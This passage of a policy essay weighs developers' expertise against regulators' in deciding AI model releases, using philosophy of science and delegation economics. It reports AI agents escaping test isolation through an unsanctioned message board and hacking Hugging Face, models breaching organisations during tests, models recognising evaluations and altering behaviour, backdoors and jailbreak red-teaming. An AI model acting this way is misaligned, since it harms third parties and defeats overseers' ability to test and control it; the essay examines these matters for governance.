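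Values also affect what researchers count as data. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical published an influential study of dioxin in rats in 1978, and pathologists later re-examined the liver slides twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once at the request of the paper industry. The three evaluations found different numbers of tumours. In the last one, the seven pathologists could not agree and had to vote. Maine relaxed its rules as a result of that evaluation. Treating doubtful growths as harmless could expose the public to more dioxin, while treating them as cancerous could burden industry unnecessarily.

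AI developers have to make the same kind of choice. Anthropic ran a trial of how much its model Claude Opus 4.5 helped people with biological protocols. Scores with the model were 1.97 times as high as scores without it, just below the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. The trial was small, and Anterola and colleagues note that the company reported no confidence interval, so the true figure could easily have been above 2. No biological fact makes 2 the point where help becomes dangerous. Someone who worried more about missing a danger than about delaying a product might have chosen 1.5.

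Developers have sometimes made the cautious choice. OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 had reached its High level of biological capability, but treated the model as if it had. Anthropic took a similar precaution with Claude Opus 4. To make these seemingly technical classifications, the companies had to judge whether it would be worse to overestimate a model's capability or to underestimate it.

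Defining thresholds more precisely can limit a developer's discretion. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making them specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict. This would make it harder for a company to explain away an unfavorable result. But evaluators could agree that a model scores 1.97 and still disagree about whether the limit should be 2.

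One objection to Rudner is that scientists can report how likely something is and let others decide what to do about it. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is correct. His reply seems hasty. If Anthropic published the 1.97 with an honest uncertainty range, a regulator could apply a stricter limit of its own, and any value judgments left in the figure would matter much less.

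Douglas argues more convincingly that scientists make many risky choices before they have a result to report, and that people who use the result may never hear about those choices. For example, testers of an AI model must decide how hard to push it for dangerous answers, and what to conclude if it may have detected the test and performed below its ability.

Philosophers still dispute how far the argument extends. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* accepts that critics were right to attack Rudner's version, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. *Inductive Risk*, a more recent paper, defends a version that covers more of science. Steele's narrower version is enough here, because a developer is giving policy advice when it tells a government that its model is safe.

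Douglas still requires good arguments for conclusions drawn from test results, and wanting a model to be safe is not evidence that it is. But a government that defers to a developer's findings also accepts, often without knowing it, the developer's view of which errors are tolerable. It could avoid some of this by deciding before the tests how much evidence of safety to require.

### Whether knowing more gives someone the right to rule

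Epistocracy is rule by those who know most. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for it, which is that political questions have true answers, only a small elite knows them, and those who know should rule. Many democrats deny that political questions have true answers, or that only a few people know them. Estlund finds neither reply conclusive. He instead disputes the inference that those who know should therefore rule, which is the expert/boss fallacy from his debate with Caplan.

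Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, observes that most people have never consented to their government as a patient consents to an operation, so he looks for another basis for its authority. Reasonable people, including mistaken ones, must be able to accept that basis, but Nazis cannot veto it because their point of view is not "qualified".

This test is hard for a developer to pass. Many signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* are thoughtful people who deny that Anthropic is a safe company. If their point of view is qualified, Anthropic's expertise does not give it authority over them, even if Anthropic is right about AI and they are wrong.

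Estlund thinks knowledge is relevant to authority. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin flips, which give everyone an equal chance and cost much less. He thinks people would reject this because they expect a vote to be at least somewhat better than chance at finding good answers. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer should not free a prisoner just because he privately thinks the jury made a mistake, but he would have little reason to respect the verdict if juries decided at random. By the same reasoning, a regulator that knew too little about AI to decide better than chance would have a weak claim to be obeyed.

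Estlund's position has problems. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), he concedes that majorities boss people too, and that some bosses are legitimate. His critics add that apparently reasonable people also reject democracy, so his test might rule out every form of government. He could reply that those people's views are not qualified, but he would then need a good reason to count the views of people who doubt Anthropic as qualified.

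Estlund also says that under epistocracy some people are permanently subject to the rule of others, whereas a voter who loses one decision may win the next. Landa and Pevnick (2019) warn that even if this is a good defence of direct democracy, it may not extend to representative democracy. The worry applies even more to regulators, most of whom are unelected. The best reply is probably that voters can elect new legislators, who can change a regulator's powers or abolish it. The public has no comparable way to remove a developer's board.

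### Brennan's reply

The philosopher Jason Brennan accepts that expertise alone does not entitle anyone to power. Caplan praises Brennan's reply to Estlund in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan argues that people who are ignorant or irrational about politics should not have power over others, and he can argue this without showing that experts have a special right to rule. He thinks excluding such people from voting would at least be less unjust than letting everyone vote.

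Brennan, like Estlund, appeals to juries. It would be wrong to imprison a defendant on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks it is similarly wrong to impose laws on people because of voters who do not know what they are doing. Suppose officials misread a test and block an AI model that would have helped researchers find new drugs. Patients who die waiting for those drugs have a complaint much like the defendant's. If nobody at a regulator can understand a virology test, the regulator should not decide alone whether a model is safe to release.

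Brennan's argument is hard to answer as an objection to ignorant regulators, but it does not justify handing the decision to developers. It requires decision makers to be competent enough, which they can be without knowing more than everyone else. A barrister knows far more law than the jurors do, but that does not mean the barrister should deliver the verdict. A regulator could become competent enough by hiring people who understand the tests or by getting independent advice about them.

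Developers would also have to meet Brennan's standard. To make the release decision competently, they would need to understand terrorist groups, hospitals and the interests of people in other countries, as well as models. We also expect jurors to be impartial, but a developer makes money from the release.

A defender of developers might say that developers don't need authority, because a company that sells a model isn't ordering anyone about, whereas a regulator that bans it is. This argument is reasonable for most products, because people who dislike them can refuse to buy them. It works badly for a model that could help someone start an epidemic, since people who never use the model could still catch the disease.

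### Whether governments already defer too much to technologists

Some critics think governments already listen too much to technical experts. In *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*, Mittelsteadt (2023) found that only four of the 26 members of the White House's National AI Advisory Committee had nontechnical backgrounds. He described every member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired, as a computer scientist, a Silicon Valley insider or an official from a technical agency. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, agrees that the government needs more technical staff, but he argues that such people cannot speak with authority about AI's effects on jobs, copyright or education.

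Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that studied whether the government should give researchers computing power and data for AI. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts, although the project responded to a largely economic concern that high costs might be keeping smaller organisations out of AI. The task force's 104-page report described in detail how the service would work but had only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. He cites market research suggesting that computing costs are usually not much of a barrier.

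The example shows that engineers can neglect an economic question, but not that they got the answer wrong. Computing costs are a barrier for anyone who wants to train a frontier model. Mittelsteadt's counts also date from 2023 and cover bodies that mostly gave advice, so they are better evidence of who took part than of who made the decisions.

If he is right, however, a regulator that took over from the developers but hired only computer scientists would have the same problem. Mittelsteadt made this criticism of proposals for a new AI agency with "tech-savvy personnel". The mix of people a regulator needs depends on the decision. Jang's example is live facial recognition, where legislators can decide whether to allow mass surveillance without knowing which algorithm the cameras use. Deciding whether to release the model in the biological weapons case would require virologists, people who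 can test AI, intelligence officers and hospital planners.

Mittelsteadt also wants more nontechnical officials to learn about AI. He points to a State Department trial in which diplomats spend several years studying a particular technology and get credit for it in their employment records.

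## Measuring how much more developers know

How much officials need to learn about AI depends on what they are missing. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a new model would help someone break into a bank. The regulator may have nobody who can run the right tests or interpret the results. It may have capable testers but no access to the model or the developer's findings. Or there may be no test that can answer the question yet, in which case the developer doesn't know either.

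A government can fix a lack of skill by hiring people, and a lack of access by obtaining models and documents. Only research can reduce ignorance that everyone shares. That ignorance gives developers no advantage, so estimates of how much more they know than regulators should exclude it.

### Staff, money and computing power

AISI's American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department and was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but most writing about it uses CAISI.

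The British figures below come from the AI Security Institute and its September 2026 job advertisement, *Misuse Red Team*. The American figures come from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* and NIST's December 2025 job advertisement, *Apply on USAJobs*.

| | AISI (UK) | CAISI (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | Less than a third of AISI's total |
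| Yearly funding | £66 million | About $15 million |
| Advertised technical pay | £65,000 to £145,000 | $120,579 to $195,200 |

CAISI's $15 million budget includes $5 million from a loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) excludes the loan and puts the American budget at about an eighth of the British one.

Both governments may soon spend more. In October 2026 Britain announced another £120 million for AISI, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. A bill before Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated that doing all the tasks the Trump administration has given CAISI would cost $84 million a year.

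Officials often blame low pay for the shortage of skilled staff. New PhDs who join AI companies frequently get twice the maximum that most federal workers can earn, according to FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. If that maximum is $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, they would be getting about $390,000.

Pay can't be the whole explanation, however, because AISI has hired more than 100 technical people with a top salary not far from CAISI's. That salary, £145,000, combines civil service pay of about £75,000 with a technical allowance of about £70,000. CAISI's more basic problem is that it can't afford many posts. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total, so $15 million would pay for just over 40 and leave nothing for computing.

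Governments can also dismiss the experts they hire. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took over at CAISI. Transformer reports that the administration's dislike of Anthropic was part of the reason. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since.

The European Union has strong legal powers but few people to use them. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act against developers, has about 145 staff, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Roughly 35 of them work on the most capable models, a job the newspaper reports will probably take more than 150. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, while AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) gives 38 and describes them as additional staff. The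 unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Its new head has a doctorate in neuroscience and has worked on matters such as telecoms policy and roaming charges, but has no direct experience of AI safety.

None of these bodies could build a frontier model. AISI spends less than $100 million a year, which is the training cost at which the AI Kill Switch Act would begin to apply. But testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. In IFP's plan for a fully equipped CAISI, computing costs only 8 per cent as much as staff and overheads. AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion.

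AISI is therefore a good but imperfect reply to Schmidt's claim that nobody outside the industry can understand what is possible. Its chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Britain got its understanding by hiring from the industry, as a defender of Schmidt could point out, but this also shows that a government can acquire that understanding. A government that spends $10 million a year on the subject lacks expertise mainly because it has chosen to spend so little.

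### Models that outsiders never see

A developer can use a model for months without offering it to anyone else. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) calls this internal deployment. Staff might use the model to write code, analyse customers' data or help design the next model. The version they use may be more dangerous than the one the public eventually gets. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may allow an internal model to read private code or start training runs.

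When a company sells a model, outsiders learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. None of these people can report on a model the company never releases, so a regulator will usually hear of it only if the company chooses to disclose it.

Regulators can ask developers for information, but a formal request under the EU's AI Act has to state its purpose and identify the information required, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An official who has never heard of a model therefore cannot ask for its test results. Kwon and Casper describe this as a circular problem, in which "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel".

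The official could solve part of the problem by asking for a list of every model the company uses internally. The threat of a fine for an incomplete answer gives the company a reason to be honest, but the official has no independent way to check that the list is complete.

Kwon and Casper compared four laws and proposals, as they stood in January 2026, and found this weakness in all of them:

- The EU requires a detailed report when a developer puts a model on the market, but for internal models it relies mainly on the company's general safety document.
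- California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the data behind them.
- New York makes developers register, which tells officials who the developers are but not what models they have.
- A proposed federal law would let officials demand a model's code and files, but they would first have to know which company to investigate.

The United States treats some other dangerous industries differently. Nuclear inspectors work inside the plants and can see monitoring data in real time. Drug companies have to send the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial plans and results before and during testing.

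The EU began using its powers in August 2026, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Some covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor models already on the market. The EU can also interview company staff during an investigation, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as AP reports. An employee who has used the tenth model is probably the person most likely to tell an official about it.

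Government access can be poor even after a model's release. Weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, the American agency that protects power grids and other critical infrastructure still could not use it. IFP adds that when officials do get briefings about frontier AI, these tend to be "high-level and sanitized". Britain's AISI has much better access because developers give it their models before release, but they do so voluntarily. The lack of guaranteed access is therefore a bigger handicap for Britain than a lack of skill, while the United States has both problems.

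### What nobody knows

Developers are also unsure where AI is heading. In a July 2026 proposal for governing advanced AI, Demis Hassabis wrote that "nobody in the world knows for sure what is going to happen from here" and that even the experts disagree (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*). Hassabis himself had disagreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun in December 2025, when LeCun called the idea of general intelligence built on language models "complete BS" and Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect".

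Hassabis was writing about the future, so his remark does not mean that Google DeepMind is ignorant about its existing models. He was also arguing for a new standards body, and uncertainty strengthened his case. Still, if the head of a leading developer says that nobody knows what will happen, it is hard to see why developers' forecasts should determine what governments do.

Some of the ignorance concerns existing models. A safety test is useful only if the model behaves in the test roughly as it would in ordinary use. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and then change their behaviour. If a model refuses every dangerous request its testers make, it might also refuse those requests from real users, or it might be refusing only because it recognised the test. Neither the developer nor the regulator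 can tell which from the refusals alone.

Rost contrasts this with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the method secret, but anyone with statistical training could assess it if a court ordered the company to disclose it. Rost says that even full access to a frontier model's internal numbers and training records would not be enough to assess a model that recognises tests.

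That may be too pessimistic about access. A developer can compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour among millions of customers, which a regulator can't do without those records. Rost also presents his broader findings as hypotheses, since they come from one person's ratings of six cases. Still, his point about tests is a reason to be less reassured when a developer says a model passed. IFP gives another example of something neither developers nor regulators know. Governments would like to know whether a foreign model contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker could trigger, but researchers have not yet worked out how to test for one.

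### The attack on Hugging Face

If developers know their own systems best, they should be the first to notice when something goes wrong. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from a House of Commons committee, describes a case from July 2026 that is a good test of this. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of a large group of AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own using other software. The agents got past the limits of the test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

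The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its agents had probably been responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face therefore knew about the break-in before OpenAI connected it to its agents. Once OpenAI had made the connection, it moved to contain the agents.

OpenAI ran the agents and the test, so nobody had better access to the evidence, but it did not work out in time what the evidence meant. A company that runs more than a thousand agents at once produces far more records than its staff can read.

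OpenAI and two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, each published a report on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. The motive could matter in practice, because a developer that blamed the attack on a search for answers might simply hide the answers better next time.

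The outsiders produced this account about five weeks after OpenAI's discovery. They could hardly have counted messages on a private board without records from OpenAI, so they had previously lacked access rather than skill.

No regulator did well here either. The committee was still asking the British AI minister for an update on 4 September, and it described the incident as "widely reported", which suggests the committee had learned of it from the news. OpenAI's lateness does not show that a public body would have been quicker.

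Anthropic itself disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests, AP reported. But the tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic therefore seems either to have noticed at least one breach late or to have waited before disclosing it.

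Two companies' failures show that a developer can have every record and still not know what its systems are doing, but they can't show how often this happens.

### Weaknesses that British testers found

Developers are often the first to warn about their own models, as Anthropic did with its biology trial and OpenAI did with its precautions for GPT-5. Outside testers usually start from what the developer has already found.

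AISI's testers still find vulnerabilities that developers missed. Part of their work is red-teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weak points. They build tools that automatically search for ways past a model's safeguards, and they share what they find with the developers. Transformer reports that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. In March 2026, the British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that AISI's tests had identified many vulnerabilities in AI models, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

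AISI has also summarised two years of its testing, in which it found at least some way around the safeguards of every system it tested, as CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reports. But developers were getting better at protecting their systems. AISI's testers at first needed only minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, but later they needed longer. Protection also varied between companies, so developers do not all have the same command of their systems.

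These results are good evidence that developers do not know everything about their models, but much weaker evidence that AISI knows more. AISI can find an important weakness in a model and still know less about it overall than the developer does. The number of weaknesses AISI found also means little unless we know how many the developer had already found and fixed.

The same two safety documents list no vulnerabilities from CAISI, although it also tests frontier models and has some of the best technical staff in Washington. CAISI may have found some that were never published, since the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments in June 2026. Its small size is another likely reason, because testers have to try many attacks before one works and AISI has more than three times as many people to try them.

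### Questioning developers and checking their answers

Officials don't need to be able to build a model to question the people who built it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, which is the ability to do a field's work, such as training a model, from interactional expertise. People with interactional expertise cannot do the work, but they have spent enough time with those who do it to discuss it fluently and recognise a bad answer. Collins had this kind of expertise in gravitational wave physics, which he had studied for years as a sociologist. He once answered technical questions about it in writing, and physicists could not reliably tell his answers from a colleague's.

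An official with interactional expertise in AI could ask a developer how long its testers had spent trying to break a safeguard, whether they had tested the version that employees use, and what result would have made the company delay the release. An official without it might not think of these questions, or might accept an answer that only sounds technical. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel worries that regulators who fall behind the leading technology become unable to ask critical questions. Companies can then overwhelm regulators with complicated information, or show them only the evidence that suits the company.

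Interactional expertise also goes out of date. Someone who left a developer two years ago may know what to ask about the methods used then but not about current ones. Von Knebel suggests that only people close to frontier development may be able to anticipate some new risks. If he is right, officials need regular contact with developers, though he warns that this contact can make officials too sympathetic to the industry.

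Asking good questions is not enough when the developer might be wrong. If an official had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its agents had attacked Hugging Face, the company would probably have said it knew of no such attack, and that answer could have been honest. Someone would have had to go through the agents' records to get a better answer.

This sort of checking takes practical skill. A model may perform much better with some tools and instructions than with others, so testers have to try different combinations to find out the most it can do. As IFP points out, they then have to read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was faulty. People who can do this have contributory expertise in testing models, even if they don't know how to train one. In its advertisement, AISI asks for scientists who can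 choose the questions and design the experiments, and for engineers who can build the systems to run them.

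## Weighing knowledge against conflicting interests

A developer that knows more about a model than any regulator can still make a worse decision about it, because the developer's interests may differ from the public's. Economists who study delegation have a simple way to weigh knowledge against interest.

Suppose someone has to decide how many months of safety testing a new model gets before release, and that some number would be best for the public. Too little testing puts people at risk, and too much delays a useful product. The decider can miss the best number by misjudging it, which is error, or by preferring a different one, which is bias.

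Economists often measure the loss from a decision as the square of its distance from the best one, so a miss of four months is four times as bad as a miss of two. A decider with bias b and error e misses by b + e, so its loss is b² + 2be + e². If its errors average zero, so does the middle term, and its expected loss is its squared bias plus its average squared error, or variance. The developer is therefore the better decider only if its advantage in knowledge (the regulator's variance minus its own) is larger than its squared bias minus the regulator's.

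Here are some invented numbers, with errors and biases in months:

| Decider | Typical error | Bias | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 4 | 1 | 16 + 1 = 17 |
| Developer | 2 | 3 | 4 + 9 = 13 |
| Developer with more bias | 2 | 4 | 4 + 16 = 20 |
| Regulator that has hired testers | 3 | 1 | 9 + 1 = 10 |

The developer with a three-month bias beats the original regulator, whose bias is only one month. The result reverses once the developer's bias exceeds about 3.6 months.

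Even with testers, a regulator knows less than the developer, but it makes better decisions than either version of the developer. It needs only an error below about 3.5 months to do better than the developer with a bias of 3. Even if that developer knew everything, its bias would still cause a loss of 9.

Outsiders rarely know exactly how biased a developer is, and this uncertainty raises the expected loss from trusting it. If its bias is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the average is still 3, but the average square is 13 instead of 9. The expected loss rises to 17, the same as the original regulator's. Uncertainty also raises the expected loss from trusting a regulator whose aims might change at the next election.

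The answer can also vary by decision. A developer knows far more than officials about how to repair a safeguard, and it probably wants a repair that works, so it should usually choose the method. The developer has much more to gain from releasing a lucrative model, and the knowledge needed for that decision is spread among many more people.

### Asking the developer for advice

A regulator could also make the decision itself after asking the developer what it knows. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a biased expert will say when nobody can check the expert's claims. Economists call such advice cheap talk.

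In the standard example, the best decision lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Here, 0 means that only vetted testers may use a model, and 1 means that anyone may. The developer knows the best point exactly, while the regulator considers every point equally likely. The developer always wants access 0.1 wider than the best point.

If the regulator believed precise claims, the developer would add 0.1 to the true figure. Once the regulator learned to subtract 0.1, the developer would add 0.2, and precise claims would soon be useless. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert can still credibly report which range the truth lies in. With a bias of 0.1 there are two ranges, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, and the regulator chooses the middle of the range the developer names. If the best point is 0.2, the developer wants 0.3. Naming the true range gets it 0.15, and the only possible lie would get it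 0.65, which is much further from what it wants, so it tells the truth.

Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, give formulas for the value of a biased expert's advice. If the developer's preferred choice is always 0.1 away from the regulator's, a regulator that takes the developer's advice has an average loss of 0.031, measured as squared error. A regulator that knew nothing and always chose 0.5 would have an average loss of 0.083. Letting the developer decide would reduce the loss to 0.01, because the developer would miss by 0.1 every time.

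*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) similarly shows that someone in charge does better by delegating to a better-informed agent than by asking for advice, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the uncertainty. In the 0-to-1 example, delegation beats advice whenever the developer would say anything useful. This is probably the best formal support for the argument from expertise. A regulator that keeps the decision loses information, because the developer will not speak frankly to someone who might overrule it.

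Delegation looks much worse when the conflict is larger. Above a bias of 0.25, the regulator can't believe anything the developer tells it, so its alternative to delegating is to ignore the developer and choose 0.5. That becomes the better option once the bias exceeds about 0.29. At a bias of 0.3, delegation loses 0.09, slightly more than choosing 0.5 would.

These figures are for the case where the developer knows everything and the regulator knows nothing. Ignorance they both share would add the same amount to every loss, so it would not change which arrangement does best. Any knowledge the regulator has of its own would weaken the case for delegation.

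Dessein also assumes that the expert already has the relevant knowledge, whereas Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the expert choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns what serves their own interests, but one who must persuade someone else knows that the listener will discount such information. In some cases in their model, this leads the expert to learn things that are equally useful to both parties, and advice then works better than delegation. A developer in full control might mostly study what customers will pay for. If it needed a regulator's approval, it would have more reason to study whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

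### Limits on the developer's discretion

A regulator could let the developer decide within limits. As *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) describes, an agent with more discretion can make better use of what it knows, but the person in charge has less control over its bias. In the 0-to-1 example with a bias of 0.3, the regulator could let the developer choose any level of access up to 0.7. The average loss would then be 0.054, compared with 0.09 under full delegation and 0.083 from guessing.

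A cap works because the developer's bias is always toward too high a level. When the best level is low, the developer still overshoots, but it uses its knowledge to choose. When the best level is high, the cap stops it from going too far. The regulator has to know the direction and rough size of the bias, but it needs no technical knowledge of the particular model.

Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person in charge worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. This is likely because an expert who fears a veto designs proposals to avoid one, so they reveal less of what the expert knows. A cap avoids this problem because the regulator sets it beforehand, not in response to the developer's proposal. But Dessein's result applies to a regulator whose only evidence is the proposal, so it is a weak objection to a veto based on the regulator's own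 tests.

*Optimal Limited Authority for Principal* (Kolotilin, Li and Li, 2013) studies a different limit, in which the person in charge commits in advance to choosing from a restricted set of decisions after hearing the expert. The expert then gives better advice, and the result can be better than letting the expert decide. However, each remaining option leans towards what the expert wants. For example, a regulator might announce three possible levels of access, all a little wider than it would like.

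A neutral mediator can also help. In Jain and Roy's account, the developer reports to a mediator, who uses a rule designed in advance to recommend a decision to the regulator. With a bias of 0.3, the developer could tell the regulator nothing useful directly, but mediation lowers the loss to 0.07. The mediator in this theory knows nothing about AI. An outside laboratory that runs its own tests on the model would also add knowledge.

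### Advisers with opposite interests

The regulator could also listen to someone biased in the opposite direction from the developer. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) describes two fully informed experts who speak in public, one after the other. Suppose a safety campaigner, who wants less access than is best, speaks before the developer. The regulator follows the campaigner unless the developer proposes an access level at least 0.2 higher, which is twice the developer's bias.

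If the best level is 0.5, the developer wants 0.6. When the campaigner truthfully recommends 0.5, the developer can object only by proposing 0.7 or more. That is at least as far from 0.6 as 0.5 is, so the developer gains nothing by objecting. If the campaigner understated the level as 0.4, the developer could object and get exactly the 0.6 it wants. Understating would therefore lead to more access than telling the truth, so the campaigner tells the truth.

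This works for every best level below 0.8. Above that, the regulator learns only that the answer lies between 0.8 and 1. Its average loss is less than 0.001, compared with 0.01 under delegation, so Dessein's result no longer holds. The table compares the main arrangements in the 0-to-1 example:

| Who decides | Loss at bias 0.1 | Loss at bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, freely | 0.010 | 0.090 |
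| Developer, up to the best cap | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Regulator, with the developer's advice | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Regulator, with two opposed advisers | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| Regulator, with no advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Consulting a second expert who is biased in the same direction doesn't help and can hurt. In one of Krishna and Morgan's examples, a regulator loses 0.0083 if it consults only the less biased expert, but at least 0.0247 if it also lets a more biased expert on the same side influence it, because the less biased expert becomes vaguer too. Two extremists on opposite sides, with biases of at least 0.5, reveal nothing. The order of speaking can also matter. In their example, pairing an extremist with a moderate fails when the extremist speaks last. The published version, *A model of expertise* (2001), adds that a longer debate with a chance of rebuttal can bring out the whole truth.

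Two developers commenting on a law that would bind them both will probably want it looser, so a regulator gains little from having them challenge each other's advice. It may still learn something if they know different things, a possibility Krishna and Morgan leave out of their calculation. Developers' interests conflict more over whether one of them may release a particular model, but its rivals have not seen the model's test results, and safety campaigners usually haven't either. For Krishna and Morgan's result to apply to AI, someone who wants more caution than the developer would need nearly the same access as the developer.

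In the more usual case, which Park and Squintani describe in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (2024), a leader chooses between an adviser with similar views but poorer information and a more biased one with better or more independent information. A regulator's own testers resemble the like-minded adviser, and the developer resembles the biased one.

### Evidence that a regulator can check

Cheap talk is advice that nobody can check, but developers also have test records, computer logs and the models themselves. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces a separate line of research, on verifiable disclosure, to papers that Grossman and Milgrom each published in 1981. They assumed that people can withhold evidence but cannot lie about it.

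Under that assumption, a sceptical regulator can learn almost everything developers know. Suppose a safety test gives scores from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and every developer has run it. A developer that scored 90 will disclose its result. If only developers with lower scores stay silent, the regulator will assume that a silent one scored about 45. A developer that scored 80 then does better by disclosing too, which lowers the regulator's estimate for those still silent. This continues until only a developer that scored 0 has no reason to disclose. In the 0-to-1 example, a regulator that learned the truth this way would lose nothing, so keeping the decision would be better than delegating it, however small the developer's bias.

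The argument fails if the regulator doesn't know whether the evidence exists. If only half of developers have run the test, a silent one may have no result to disclose, so the regulator can't fairly assume that it scored badly. Developers that scored below about 41 will then stay silent and pass for ones that never ran the test. If 90 per cent have run it, only those that scored below about 24 can do this. The exact numbers depend on the example, but a regulator gains a lot from knowing which tests a developer has run.

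Internal models that officials have never heard of are a serious problem. Another is that a company can run several tests and show only the best result. A law requiring particular tests and a list of models would address both problems fairly well, provided that someone could check the list and read the results.

### What makes a developer biased

Competition is one influence on a developer's bias, although nobody has measured that bias in months of testing. If a company delays a model by six weeks and a rival does not, the company may lose customers for years. The public loses much less, because it can use the rival's model in the meantime. The company therefore has more reason to hurry than the public does.

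Revenue also influences developers. A developer earns money from releasing a model, while much of any harm may fall on people who never bought it. The size of this conflict can vary. In Jain and Roy's example, a factory manager who wants to run a larger division becomes less believable about local conditions when the market outlook is good, because she gains more from exaggerating. By the same logic, regulators should be most sceptical of a developer's advice about the models it expects to earn the most from.

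Revenue can also make a developer too cautious. If a model saves a hospital $10 million and the hospital pays $1 million for it, the developer has little financial reason to care about the other $9 million. A company that fears bad publicity might hold back a medical tool that would have helped many more people than it hurt.

Limited liability encourages companies to take more risk. Shareholders can lose the value of their shares, but they do not have to pay the company's remaining debts. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of harm, its shareholders would therefore lose at most 15 per cent of that amount, and other people would bear the rest.

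Suppose this company expects to make $30 billion in profit by releasing a model. If it had to pay for all the harm, the release would be worthwhile only if the chance of the disaster was below 0.3 per cent. But because the company can lose no more than $1.5 trillion, the release is worthwhile to it whenever the chance is below 2 per cent. It would accept almost seven times as much risk, even if it understood the model perfectly. Victims might also struggle to prove in court that the model caused the harm, so the company could expect to pay even less.

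Limited liability explains less about the worst risks. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the company's executives and shareholders too, so they have a strong personal reason to avoid it. They could still accept a higher risk of it than most people would if they expected great wealth or a place in history in return.

### Whether reputation and mission reduce the bias

Defenders of developers can reply that companies care about more than immediate sales. A developer that hid a danger could lose customers, staff and influence over new laws. Some founders also worried about AI long before they could make money from it. If a safety mission reduced a developer's bias from 4 to 3 in the earlier example, the developer's loss would fall from 20 to 13, moving from above the original regulator's loss to below it.

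Reputation works best against harms that happen often and that people can trace to a company. If a chatbot regularly gives customers wrong answers, they will notice and leave. Reputation works less well against rare disasters. A company that runs a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, and by then it will have an excellent reputation. A company may also hide bad news to protect its reputation, if it expects the news to do more damage than being caught hiding it would.

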